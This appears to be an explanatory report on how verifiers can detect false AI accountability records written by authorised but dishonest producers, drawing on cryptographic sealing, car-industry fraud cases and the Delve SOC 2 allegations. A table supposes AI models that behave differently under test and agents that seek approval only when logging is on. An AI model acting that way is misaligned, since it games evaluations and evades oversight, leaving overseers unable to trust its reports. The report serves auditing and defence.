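# Verifying AI accountability records when the author is authorised but dishonest

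## What the records are and what a signature on them proves

Companies that build and run AI systems keep accountability records so that people outside the engineering team can judge those systems. A record may contain a model's test results, a log of what an AI agent did, or an argument that a system is safe enough to release. The producer is the person, organisation or program that writes the record. The verifier is whoever has to decide whether the record is true, such as an auditor, a regulator, a customer or an outside researcher. The producer usually knows far more about the system than the verifier, and often stands to lose money or permission to operate if the record looks bad.

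Engineers often propose digital signatures and related cryptographic tools to make these records trustworthy. These tools protect strongly against changes to a record, but much less against an authorised producer who puts something false in it.

### Model cards, audit trails and safety cases

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe what the model is for and how well it works. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, lists the usual contents: basic information, intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones, performance measurements, descriptions of the training and evaluation data, and caveats. A system card is longer and covers a whole product, which may combine several models with access controls, usage rules and monitoring for abuse.

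Customers read these cards to choose a product, developers to decide whether to build on a model, and regulators when they open an inquiry. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which argues for standard machine-readable labels, states that such summaries already speed up procurement and regulatory review, although most have no standard format. Developers therefore choose what to include. In its card for the model LLaMA, Meta gave the share of training data from each source, such as 67 percent from a filtered collection of web pages. For LLaMA 2 it disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA complains that, because disclosure is uneven, readers cannot tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it. The unevenness also helps a dishonest developer hide omissions, because a gap in a voluntary document looks ordinary.

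*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing too, and cites the flight data recorder as a precedent. Investigators use an audit trail to find out what led to an accident, and auditors use it to test what a company says about its conduct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose agent (a language model that acts by calling software tools) sends documents by email. The firm states that a person approves every external message, and only a log of the actual messages and approvals could settle whether that is true.

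The harness, the code that passes the model's requests to its tools, normally writes an agent's log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, which their own running code writes, and the other thirteen kept no such log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will make logging compulsory for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao points out that the article requires a system to be able to record events but does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

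A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe, with evidence cited for each step. Safety-critical industries have long used the similar assurance case, and Brundage and colleagues describe how assessors in those industries judge audit trails as evidence within it. A safety case is written for whoever decides whether the system may go into service, which may be a licensing authority or, for much of today's AI, the developer's own management.

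A tester's log supplies the failure rate in the model card, and the safety case cites that rate as a reason to release the model. One false line in the log can therefore reach a regulator in a safety case that is otherwise sound.

### Who might falsify a record

An outsider might alter a record by breaking into the storage system or by intercepting the file on its way to the auditor. An insider might edit a record that was true when its author wrote it, for example by deleting an awkward entry after an accident. Research on secure logging developed in response to threats like these. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) cites early work by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey on protecting the audit records of a machine that an attacker later compromises.

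A dishonest producer uses legitimate access to write or approve a record that is false or misleading from the start, without a break-in or a stolen key. Defences against the outsider and the later editor compare a record with its own earlier state. They can't detect a lie told when the record was written, because no true earlier state exists. This report is about the dishonest producer, and the other two adversaries matter mainly because most available tools address them.

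### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who keeps a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

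A digital signature adds an identity. The signer creates it with a private key and publishes a matching public key that others can use to check it. As IEEE's *non repudiation* explains, a verifier who can check but not sign cannot have forged the signature, whereas two parties who share one secret key could each have forged the other's messages. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the US federal standard, lists three uses for signatures: detecting unauthorised modifications, authenticating the signer, and giving a third party evidence that the signer really did sign, which is called non-repudiation. A dishonest producer's false entry is authorised, so a check for unauthorised modifications does not catch it. Strictly, the signature points to a key. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute behind the signature standard, describes the origin of signed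 data as the "entity in possession of the private key", so the verifier also needs a reliable way of knowing whose key it is.

A hash chain applies the fingerprint to a sequence. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry. AIREP, the protocol that Abak proposes for recording individual decisions by AI systems, uses such a chain. To hash a record, the program sets aside the record's own hash and signature fields and puts the rest, including the previous record's hash, into a standard form, so that any two programs will obtain exactly the same bytes. It then adds a label for the type of record and applies SHA-256. The producer signs the resulting hash. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a string of zeros as the previous hash.

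The producer of a record can type any date into it, so that date does not prove when the record was written. A trusted timestamp comes from another party, which receives a hash of the file, adds the time and signs both. The timestamp shows that the file existed by that time, which prevents backdating. It does not show whether or when the events described in the file took place.

A transparency log combines these parts in a public, append-only list in which readers can notice later changes or removals. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026), an internet standard, sets out the procedure. An issuer signs a statement and submits it. The log's operator checks the signature, applies a published admission policy, adds the statement and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the list includes it. The operator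 also records the time of registration. An operator could commit fraud mainly by equivocation, which means showing different versions of the list to different readers. Readers guard against this by checking their receipts against one shared list. An issuer may register only the hash of a large or sensitive document, so the public can see that the issuer filed something but cannot read it.

The word "seal" will do for any hash, hash chain or signature that shows a record is unchanged since the producer sealed it.

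### A false entry in a valid chain

Suppose a company tests a model on three days. Each day a tester sends it 100 harmful requests and counts how many the model answers instead of refusing. The true counts are 3, 19 and 4, but the tester logs the 19 as 2.

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy fingerprint. Each entry's value is 100 times the day number, plus the logged count. Its fingerprint is 7 times the previous fingerprint, plus the value, reduced to the remainder after dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

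| Day | True count | Logged count | Value of the entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 103 | 7 × 0 + 103 = 103 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 | 202 | 7 × 103 + 202 = 923 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 304 | 7 × 923 + 304 = 6,765, remainder 783 |

The company signs 783, obtains a trusted timestamp for it and registers it in a transparency log. A month later a verifier takes the three entries, repeats the arithmetic and gets 103, 923 and 783. Each entry links correctly to the one before. The signature matches the company's public key, the timestamp is valid, and the receipt shows that the log includes 783. Every check passes, but the model card reports 9 failures in 300 requests, or 3 percent, when there were actually 26, or nearly 9 percent.

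The number 19 never entered the calculation, so no later step could recover it. A stronger hash function would not help, because it would also be computed from the 2 that the tester typed. Dai and colleagues ran an equivalent test with real software, and the chain verified for all 28 of their falsely written records.

The same chain can expose later edits. If an employee changes the logged 2 to a 0, the day 2 fingerprint becomes 921 and no longer matches 923. A more careful employee would recompute the whole chain as 103, 921 and 769, which is internally consistent, but the last fingerprint would not match the 783 that other people hold. Zhao therefore wants a party outside the operator to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash. Abak likewise warns that an attacker can fabricate a complete new chain that passes every internal check.

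If an honest colleague finds the lie and restores the 19, the day 2 fingerprint becomes 940 and the verifier sees the same alarm as for a fraudulent edit, because the seal protects a false entry as firmly as a true one. The proper correction is to leave the old entry standing and add a new one. Birkholz and colleagues likewise let an issuer supersede an earlier statement by registering another.

### What a seal does give

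A seal still helps against a dishonest producer because it commits that producer to one version of the record. The company cannot give the regulator a count of 2 and a customer a count of 5 if both compare what they received with the same registered hash. It also cannot plausibly deny having signed the record, or quietly improve it when questions start. If the truth comes out another way, such as through a repeated test or a witness, the sealed record becomes evidence against its signer. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable".

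Early sealing also makes lying harder. A tester who must seal each day's count that evening has to decide whether to lie before knowing what the next day's results or next month's investigation will show. A tester who seals the log at the end of the quarter can first adjust the entries to agree with one another.

Accountability depends on somebody being able to notice the falsehood. Transparency logs became known for their use with web certificates, the digital documents that vouch for a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) states that the logs do not themselves prevent an authority from issuing a wrong certificate, but let interested parties detect it, particularly those the certificates name. A site's owner knows whether it asked for a certificate, so it can spot an unexpected one. Few AI records have such a reader, and nobody outside the company knows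 that the day 2 count should have been 19.

Omissions can go undetected in a similar way. Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and advise verifiers to reject any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a log they trust. That rule stops a company from relying on an unregistered document, but it doesn't expose a bad test result that the company neither registers nor shows to anyone.

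A seal also stops being reliable if the mathematics behind it is broken. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they named no algorithms, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular signature scheme is affected. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that three days earlier the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to inventory their cryptography, including digital signatures. The two companies' findings do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which include two signature schemes approved in August 2024, according to IEEE's *Digital signatures*.

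A broken signature scheme would help dishonest producers of accountability records as well as forgers, because once anyone can forge a company's signature, the company can disown a genuine one. A verifier who may need a record in ten years has reason to ask for one of the newer schemes and to keep independent receipts that date from before any break.

### How the designers of AI audit evidence put the limit

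Abak concedes that "a valid signature does not make a producer honest." AIREP sorts records into three assurance classes. The lowest shows only that a record is well formed and consistent with its own hash. The middle class adds that the signature belongs to a producer whose key the verifier has accepted. The highest also requires an independent witness to have signed the latest hash in the chain, which rules out a stale or shortened copy. None of the classes shows that the record describes the event truthfully, and Abak adds that a witness may collude.

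AIREP also separates a decision, the delivery of an instruction, the execution of an action and the observed effect, which a single log line often combines. A record that a system decided to block an action is therefore not evidence that the action was stopped. Each record also has a field for what it covers and what it does not. This helps a verifier when the producer is honest but limited, but a dishonest producer can misstate the coverage.

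*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that assigns responsibility when a group of AI agents, robots and human supervisors causes harm. Every message carries its author's signature and the hashes of the messages it acts on, and a recorder seals the messages into an append-only record. The attacker in the paper's model may control any of the participants, interfere with the network, and forge or delete entries. But an insider signing malicious content with a valid key "is not an attack on the record". The signature is valid and the system attributes the message to its author, as intended. The paper assumes that nobody steals a key, but not that insiders behave well. A separate analysis checks whether a participant broke one of the duties registered for its role.

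That analysis can catch some liars. It checks a participant's signed messages against each other and against the signed inputs the participant received, without knowing the right answer, so a program fails if its final answer contradicts its own signed working. Du and Chen also prove that when participants can follow their duties and still make honest mistakes, no rule of this kind can both clear all conduct that follows those duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. A tester who signed a count of 2 and false notes to match would satisfy a duty to report whatever the notes contain. The analysis would find the contradiction only if the record also contained the model's actual replies in messages signed by someone other than the tester.

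## Stating the claim and listing the ways it could be false

A verifier needs to know exactly what a producer claims before looking for lies in it. Producers rarely write claims that one check could settle, so the verifier's first job is to split each claim into separate statements and note who supplied the evidence for each.

The example from here on is an invented company that sells an AI agent that answers email, moves money and manages files. In its model card, the company reports that the released model complied with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 1.2 percent. Its audit trail of 10,000 agent runs records that a human approved every risky action. In its safety case, the company argues that the agent can be deployed because the model seldom agrees to do harm and a person stops any harmful action it attempts. The company has sealed all three documents, and every seal is valid.

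### Breaking the claims into parts

The 1.2 percent looks like a single fact, but it can mislead a reader if any of six statements is false.

| Part of the claim | What has to be true | Who wrote the evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | The company tested the same version that it released | Its engineers, in a build log | A more cautious version took the test |
| Which test | The 1,000 requests cover the harms that matter | Its safety team, which chose the requests | The team dropped requests that the model tends to answer |
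| Which conditions | The model ran with the instructions, filters and settings that customers get | Its test software, in a settings file | The tester added an extra filter |
| Which result | The model complied 12 times | Its test software, which saved the replies, and a grader that the company picked | The tester changed the count, or the grader passed half-answers as refusals |
| Who approved it | A manager with the authority to do so read the results and accepted them | The manager | Someone else signed, or the manager signed without reading |
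| What is missing | No other run of the test gave a worse result | Nobody, unless the company listed every run | The company ran the test many times and published the best result |

The company wrote all of this evidence. A verifier learns little from finding that the build log, the settings file and the model card agree, because a dishonest company could have made them agree.

A missing result is especially hard to notice because everything in the published record may be genuine. Suppose the model's true compliance rate is 2 percent, and each run of the test draws a fresh set of 1,000 requests. By luck alone, about 4 runs in 100 will produce 12 or fewer harmful replies. A company that runs the test 20 times and publishes only the lowest count has a slightly better than even chance of reporting 1.2 percent or less, backed by a fully accurate log of the published run.

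The audit trail needs different treatment because the company claims that a human approved *every* risky action. One unapproved risky payment refutes that claim, but thousands of genuine approvals do not prove it if some runs are missing. The verifier has to check whether the 10,000 runs are all the runs in the period, which actions the company counts as risky, and whether someone with the authority to decide approved each one beforehand. Nearly all the evidence on these points comes from the harness, which is the company's own code. The company might also be able to make the claim true but almost worthless without a false entry. If its rule counts only payments above $10,000 as risky, the harness will accurately log smaller ones as routine, and the claim will not cover them.

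The safety case has every weakness of the other two documents, and its author adds further claims, for instance that the 1,000 requests resemble what real users will ask. It also depends on the approvals being real, so that a harmful request has to get past both the model and a person. If the harness wrote the approvals by itself, the model is the only barrier, and 12 in every 1,000 harmful requests lead to an action that nobody reviews.

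*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable list for reports on AI evaluations. It covers who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The paper also scores 20 reports, published between October 2023 and February 2025, from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators. A verifier who suspects the producer would particularly want those last two items. However, the scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a producer who invented a full set of details would get the maximum score.

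### How authorised producers have falsified records

The list of possible lies is endless, so it helps a verifier to know which ones producers have told. The best available evidence comes from the car industry, where regulators and customers have long relied on documents that manufacturers write about their own products. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), for example, approves a type of car after reviewing sample vehicles and documents and auditing the manufacturer's quality control. An official examiner watches some of the tests, and the manufacturer submits its own results for the others. The manufacturer then inspects each car it builds and issues a certificate, so the state does not have to see the car.

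*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) collects thirteen failures of compliance documents that became public between 2012 and 2024. Five rest on a court judgment or another official ruling, and in the other eight the company admitted the facts. Both researchers work for a firm that develops software for such documents, so they have a commercial interest in finding the existing checks weak. They sort the cases into five mechanisms, or ways the evidence went wrong.

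Fabrication means inventing or altering evidence so that a product appears to pass. Deka and Sarkar put four cases in this category, at Mitsubishi, Hino, Daihatsu and the airbag maker Takata. From about 2000, Takata gave carmakers false test reports that concealed ruptures in its airbag inflators, and the US eventually recalled about 46 million of them. According to Deka and Sarkar, fabrication works when the record is "the only witness to the event it described". It can be as small as changing one value. The Daihatsu Third-Party Committee's *調査報告書* (2023), a report by three outside experts on Toyota's small-car subsidiary, describes a side-collision test in May 1998 in which the crash dummy's chest was compressed by more than the legal limit of 42 millimetres. The tester altered a value in the data system, printed a result of 41.5 and handed it to the examiner witnessing the test.

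In the largest group, with five cases, the tests produced real data but did not follow the prescribed procedure. Suzuki calculated driving resistance for 26 models by adding up measurements of separate components instead of letting the whole car coast, as the rules required. Its later re-tests indicated that the published fuel figures were not overstated. Toyota ran some tests under harsher conditions than the rules required, such as a fuel-leak test with an 1,800-kilogram barrier instead of an 1,100-kilogram one. Employees at General Motors' Indian business set aside specially tuned, cleaner engines and installed them for inspections, which was much worse. The group mixes deception with shortcuts that did no evident harm, and a reader who sees only the results cannot tell them apart. An AI company can do something similar by testing a version that users don't get, as Meta did when it entered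 a customised variant of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard.

Two cases involve unauthorised approval. At five Nissan plants, trainees routinely carried out final inspections reserved for certified inspectors, and Subaru had a similar practice. The inspections did take place, and Deka and Sarkar do not dispute the results, but the people who decided whether a car passed had no authority to do so. Nissan recalled about 1.21 million vehicles for re-inspection.

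False supplier data can also enter an honest company's records. Kobe Steel, for example, rewrote inspection certificates that hundreds of its customers relied on. A customer who files such a certificate unknowingly creates a false record.

Volkswagen is the one case of the remaining mechanism, a product that behaves differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about eleven million vehicles worldwide had the type of engine involved. It pleaded guilty to three felony counts, and in April 2017 a US court imposed a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

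Volkswagen submitted real emissions measurements, and its certification documents agreed with one another. Comparing the tested car with the car on sale would not have exposed the fraud, because both contained the same software. Deka and Sarkar conclude that cross-checking the documents could not have exposed it, and that somebody had to observe the cars outside the test. University researchers raised the first questions, and regulators then measured cars in ordinary use.

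Each of the five mechanisms could appear in any of the example company's documents.

| Mechanism | Model card | Audit trail | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The tester counts 31 harmful replies and enters 12 | The harness writes approvals for actions that nobody saw | The author cites a review of hazards that never took place |
| Non-prescribed procedure | The tester switches on a filter that customers do not get | The harness logs one click on "approve all" as a separate decision on each action | The author uses a test of the chatbot to support a claim about the agent |
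| Unauthorised approval | An engineer signs in place of the head of safety | Another program, or a contractor with no authority, approves the actions | A sales manager accepts a risk that only the safety board may accept |
| False supplier data passed on | The company copies the 1.2 percent from the firm that supplied the model | A payment provider reports a transfer as blocked when it went through | The author relies in good faith on a false model card |
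| Different behaviour under test | The model refuses requests that resemble known tests and answers others | The agent asks for approval when logging is on and acts alone when it is off | Every cited document is accurate, but the system is unsafe in use |

Deka and Sarkar's five mechanisms do not fully match the questions about the 1.2 percent. Their "fabrication" covers both inventing an event and rewriting the record of a real one. A verifier should keep the two apart, because a rewrite may leave an accurate original behind. Substitution means testing something other than what the record describes. General Motors' Indian business did this by swapping engines, and it also happens when a test uses the wrong software.

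The five mechanisms also leave out omission, meaning withholding an unfavourable result. The cost of car testing may be one reason. The Daihatsu committee found that its crash testers had few cars and effectively a single attempt, so they could not repeat a test until they got a good result. An AI company can cheaply repeat a test of 1,000 requests, so a verifier should expect omission to be more common in AI records than the car cases suggest.

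### How the thirteen cases came to light

Deka and Sarkar also recorded how each falsehood was discovered. In seven cases they credit the company with reporting itself. Regulators uncovered two: the unqualified inspectors at Nissan, and the overstated fuel economy of Hyundai and Kia, whose figures did not match the EPA's own laboratory tests. Customers or other outsiders uncovered Volkswagen's and Mitsubishi's. Nissan, for which Mitsubishi was building minicars, noticed the Mitsubishi discrepancy during joint development. Internal escalation exposed the prepared engines in India and incidents on the road exposed Takata, but routine document checks uncovered none of the falsehoods.

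Deka and Sarkar define routine checks as a customer's review of a supplier's paperwork, the acceptance of certificates on delivery, outside audits of a company's quality system, and the manufacturer's own final sign-off. They exclude regulators' inspections and customers' own measurements. The zero therefore applies to people who read and approve documents, not to people who tested the cars.

The thirteen cases also cannot show how often document checks fail, because a falsehood that a customer's quality department catches seldom reaches the newspapers. Even if such departments had stopped nine false certificates in ten, the thirteen public cases could look the same. Deka and Sarkar acknowledge that their collection samples the "catastrophic tail" and write that thirteen cases support "a reading, not a statistic".

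The cases do show that a false record can pass document checks for a very long time. Mitsubishi had used an improper test method since 1991, and Daihatsu's oldest known falsification dates from 1989. In fiscal 2018, after scandals at other carmakers, Daihatsu's internal auditors looked for this kind of fraud in the company's approval process. They interviewed staff, read test documents and concluded that the internal and external checks were too tight to leave any room for falsifying data. The committee later found a considerable number of falsifications in every year from 2014 onwards. Deka and Sarkar's choice of cases cannot explain the audit's failure, since the auditors examined the process while the fraud was going on and cleared it.

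### How voluntary the self-reports were

Seven of the thirteen cases were self-reported, but two of those seven were responses to official instructions, so the count is weak evidence that dishonest producers usually confess in the end. MLIT told all manufacturers on 18 May 2016 to examine their emissions and fuel-economy testing, and Suzuki reported on 31 May. The five carmakers that admitted irregularities on 3 June 2024, which Deka and Sarkar count as one case, were replying to an order that the ministry had sent to 85 companies in January.

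That order also gives a rough idea of how common such falsification might be. In August 2024 the ministry announced the final results in *型式指定申請における不正行為の有無等に関する調査報告結果について* (MLIT, 2024). Of the 85 companies, 5 reported irregularities, or about 6 percent. But each company investigated itself, so the other 80 companies' clean reports are also accountability records by producers with a reason to lie. An investigation of the truck maker Hino, whose fraud became public in 2022, found that it had reported falsely to the ministry in 2016, the year the ministry told all manufacturers to check their testing.

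Deka and Sarkar also class Daihatsu as a self-report, and they begin its story in December 2023, when the committee published its findings. But the company had admitted wrongdoing that April, when it stated that someone had "reported internally" a violation in its side-collision tests (Daihatsu, 2023). Insurance Journal's *Toyota-Subsidiary Daihatsu Rigged Safety Tests for 88,000 Cars* (2023) adds that the company credited a whistleblower. Testers had cut a notch into the door trim of the test cars so that it would not break into a sharp edge, but the cars on sale had no notch.

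The committee later corrected the phrase "reported internally". An insider had gone to an outside body, which then alerted Daihatsu. Employees had used the company's own reporting line 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023, according to the Daihatsu Third-Party Committee's *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), a summary of the full report. None of those messages pointed to the fraud, though some touched on its causes. The committee took this as evidence that staff did not trust the company to correct itself.

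Daihatsu therefore belongs under whistleblowing, which Deka and Sarkar group with internal escalation. Suzuki and the five carmakers are also excluded because they were responding to an order. That leaves four self-reports, from Kobe Steel, Subaru, Hino and Toyota Industries. Even Subaru's admission came in the same month as Nissan's, when the whole industry's inspections were under suspicion. The evidence suggests that much of what the companies "self-reported" came out under pressure from regulators and insiders.

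### What a comparison of documents found at Daihatsu

Document checking did eventually expose a false report at Daihatsu. After the April admission, the company compared the test reports it had submitted to regulators with the laboratory reports behind them. For two hybrid models, sold as the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize, the rules required a collision with a pole on each side of the car. An examiner was to witness the left-side test, and Daihatsu was to submit its own result for the right side. When its testers ran their own test in June 2021, a month before the witnessed one, they mistakenly hit the left side. The employee who wrote the report noticed the error, had neither the time nor a car for another test, and submitted the left-side figures as right-side ones. The submitted report did not match the laboratory report, and on 19 May 2023 Daihatsu announced a second violation.

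The committee found 174 more falsifications. Of these, 143 were false entries in reports submitted to regulators, and the committee discovered many of them because they did not match the laboratory's own records. Another 28 were improper changes to test cars or equipment. No one outside the department that ran the crash tests had routinely compared the reports with the laboratory's records, although doing so required no new tests.

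The remaining 3 were manipulations of the raw data, including the altered chest measurement of 1998. The committee found no test data that directly proved any of these manipulations, and it relied on what the people involved said. The number may be small partly because of the search method, since comparing documents reveals a lie only when an honest version is on file.

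## Reading the record on its own

Daihatsu's investigators could open the laboratory's files, but a customer or an outside researcher usually has only the document the producer published. They can still check whether the numbers are possible, whether the document's parts are consistent, and whether the text looks too much like other documents from the same source. A contradiction within the document shows that something is wrong, even without outside evidence.

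### Numbers that cannot be right

Suppose a model card gives a score of 83.7 percent on a test of 250 equally weighted questions. Each question is worth 0.4 percentage points. A model with 209 correct answers scores 83.6 percent and one with 210 scores 84.0, so no number of correct answers gives 83.7.

The card must therefore be wrong or incomplete, but the producer may not have lied. The tester could have run the test three times and pooled the answers, since 628 correct out of 750 rounds to 83.7 percent. The tester could also have dropped five questions that crashed, since 205 out of 245 rounds to the same figure. A grader who gives quarter marks could have reached it with 209.25 out of 250. The verifier should ask how the producer calculated the score without suggesting any of these explanations, because a dishonest producer will accept whichever one fits.

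The check gets weaker as the test gets longer. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0 to 100.0. A 250-question test can produce only 251 of them, so a figure picked at random has about a three in four chance of being impossible. A 1,000-question test can produce all of them, so the example company's 1.2 percent of 1,000 harmful requests would pass, as would any other percentage it reported to one decimal place. Reporting a second decimal place restores the check, since 1.23 percent of 1,000 requests is not a whole number. But a liar who invents a count and calculates the percentage from it will always pass.

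A reader can also check totals against their parts. Suppose the company splits its 1,000 requests into 400 about fraud, with a compliance rate of 2.0 percent, and 600 about weapons, with a rate of 0.5 percent. Those rates give 8 and 3 harmful replies, or 11 in total, but the headline figure corresponds to 12. Someone may have changed one number and forgotten to update the others.

A card's margin of error can conflict with its other figures in the same way. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of requests. For a rate of 1.2 percent over 1,000 requests, it gives about 0.7 percentage points. A margin of 0.2 points would require about 11,400 requests, so if the card states that margin, either the margin or the number of requests is wrong.

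### Dates, versions and sequences

Dates and version numbers can contradict each other too. A test cannot have taken place before the engineers built the version it names, and a settings file from March cannot list a filter that the company introduced in April. In the example company's audit trail, the reader can check that each approval came before the action it approved. If one manager approved 300 payments in a minute, the clicks may be genuine, but the manager did not review each payment. A jump in the run numbers from 4,116 to 4,118 suggests a missing run, but there would be no gap if the harness assigned the numbers after somebody removed the run.

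Checks like these mostly catch people who edit by hand and forget something. Software makes fewer such slips. If a harness calculates its totals from its own entries, the totals will match the entries whether or not the entries are true, so correct arithmetic in a machine-written log is not a sign of honesty.

### Comparing documents from one source

A reader with several documents from the same source can also look for passages that are the same but should differ. The accusations against Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, are a recent example. Delve sold software that helped companies obtain security certifications, above all SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports. In a SOC 2 report, the client describes its systems and security measures, and an independent accountant tests those measures, writes up the results and signs an opinion. Business customers ask for the report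 before they trust a supplier with their data. The report covers security rather than a model's behaviour, but its readers face the same problem, and Delve's clients included AI companies.

DeepDelver (2026) accused the company Delve of fraud in *Delve*, a Substack post. The anonymous author, who worked for one of Delve's clients and pooled information with people at others, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' opinions itself and gave clients false evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place. Sherry dates the post to 18 March 2026 in *The Delve Scandal*, an article for the business magazine Inc.

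The post drew on a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to clients' reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and searched them for typical sentences. One sentence, about software that scans devices automatically, appeared in 493 of them. Another, always with the same grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. The often repeated figure of 493 out of 494 therefore refers to reports that share one sentence. The broader claim that the reports were nearly identical rests on further searches and side-by-side comparisons. The leak also contained drafts and files filled with test values such as "sdf", so 494 is not the number of completed audits.

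Clients who buy the same product and adopt its standard policies will describe their security in similar words, but the auditor's results should vary more, because they depend on what happened at each client. The leak included 259 Type II reports, which cover how well security measures worked over a period of months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 had the same test results, down to a missing word in the statement that the auditor could not test the response to incidents because "there no security incidents reported". Each report also stated that the client had not changed its key staff significantly or lost a customer.

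Suppose each company has a 90 percent chance of keeping every customer for the whole period, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 did so is about one in 700 billion. If each company's chance is 99 percent, the chance for all 259 rises to about 7 percent. The argument is therefore strong for lost customers and weaker for security incidents, which a small company may rarely notice or record. DeepDelver allows that 250 companies might really have gone without an incident, and puts more weight on the shared mistake. That mistake shows that someone copied the text, but an auditor could have copied it after doing the work.

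The allegation that the opinions came before the evidence relies on drafts. Some already contained the opinion and test results when the client had not yet supplied its description, network diagram or signature. An auditor might have prepared standard wording and planned to revise it, so DeepDelver also compared drafts with the final reports that clients published. For a company called Ziina, the only difference DeepDelver found was the audit firm's digital signature. If that is right, nobody revised the wording. The drafts don't show what other evidence an auditor may have looked at, such as screenshots that clients uploaded.

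A customer holding a single report could have noticed some of the problems:

- Every Type II report listed insurance against cyber incidents as a security measure, but the result beside it was about whether any incidents had occurred.
- A report on Duos Edge, part of a listed company, stated that the audit covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It contained tests of security only.
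- A draft with one audit firm's name on the cover carried another firm's licence number.

A reader can find the first two by comparing parts of the report, but finding the third requires searching for the licence number. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a legal commentary on the case, recommends asking similar questions of any SOC 2 report: what it covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and whether the findings make sense. It also says that a statement of "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should make a reader curious. An ordinary customer cannot check for that pattern, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and only the leak made it possible to compare hundreds of them.

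Professional reviewers are better placed. American accounting firms must let other accountants check samples of their work, which is called peer review. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports new guidance for these reviewers from the accountants' professional body. Under the guidance, work does not meet professional standards if a firm's engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures because the firm did not consider each client's risks. The guidance applies to audits in general and is not a finding about Delve.

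### What is alleged about Delve and what is established

Delve denies the accusations. After an earlier email to clients made similar claims, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, sent a reply that DeepDelver reproduces. He called the claims falsified, assured clients that their audit reports were valid, and said that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. After the post appeared, Kaushik and his co-founder, Selin Kocalar, released a video statement on 3 April 2026. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes Kaushik as saying that the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". The founders called the source a malicious actor and not a whistleblower.

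According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, Delve also says that it only provides software and that independent, licensed auditors issue every final report and opinion. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and treats the accusations as proven, so its own verdict carries little weight. The two sides agree that Delve exposed the spreadsheet and that the linked documents included drafts. They disagree about who wrote the opinions and whether the auditors did any testing. The auditors' dated working papers would be the best evidence on both points.

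Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Kocalar described this as "parting ways". An investor's decision to leave doesn't prove anything about the reports. Delve also faces lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed federal class action by job applicants and workers, who say that the recruiting firm Mercor and its suppliers, including Delve, negligently failed to protect their personal data. WeMoral dates a class action against Delve in northern California to 21 April 2026. These are plaintiffs' claims, and the fraud is still an allegation. None of the coverage mentions a court ruling, a criminal charge or a regulator's finding that Delve falsified reports.

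### A controlled test of readers

Nobody outside Delve and its auditors knows which reports were false, so the case cannot show how often a careful reader is right. Dai and colleagues could measure that because they made the false records themselves. Their records were logs of AI agents that fix software, and readers had to judge each log with almost no other evidence.

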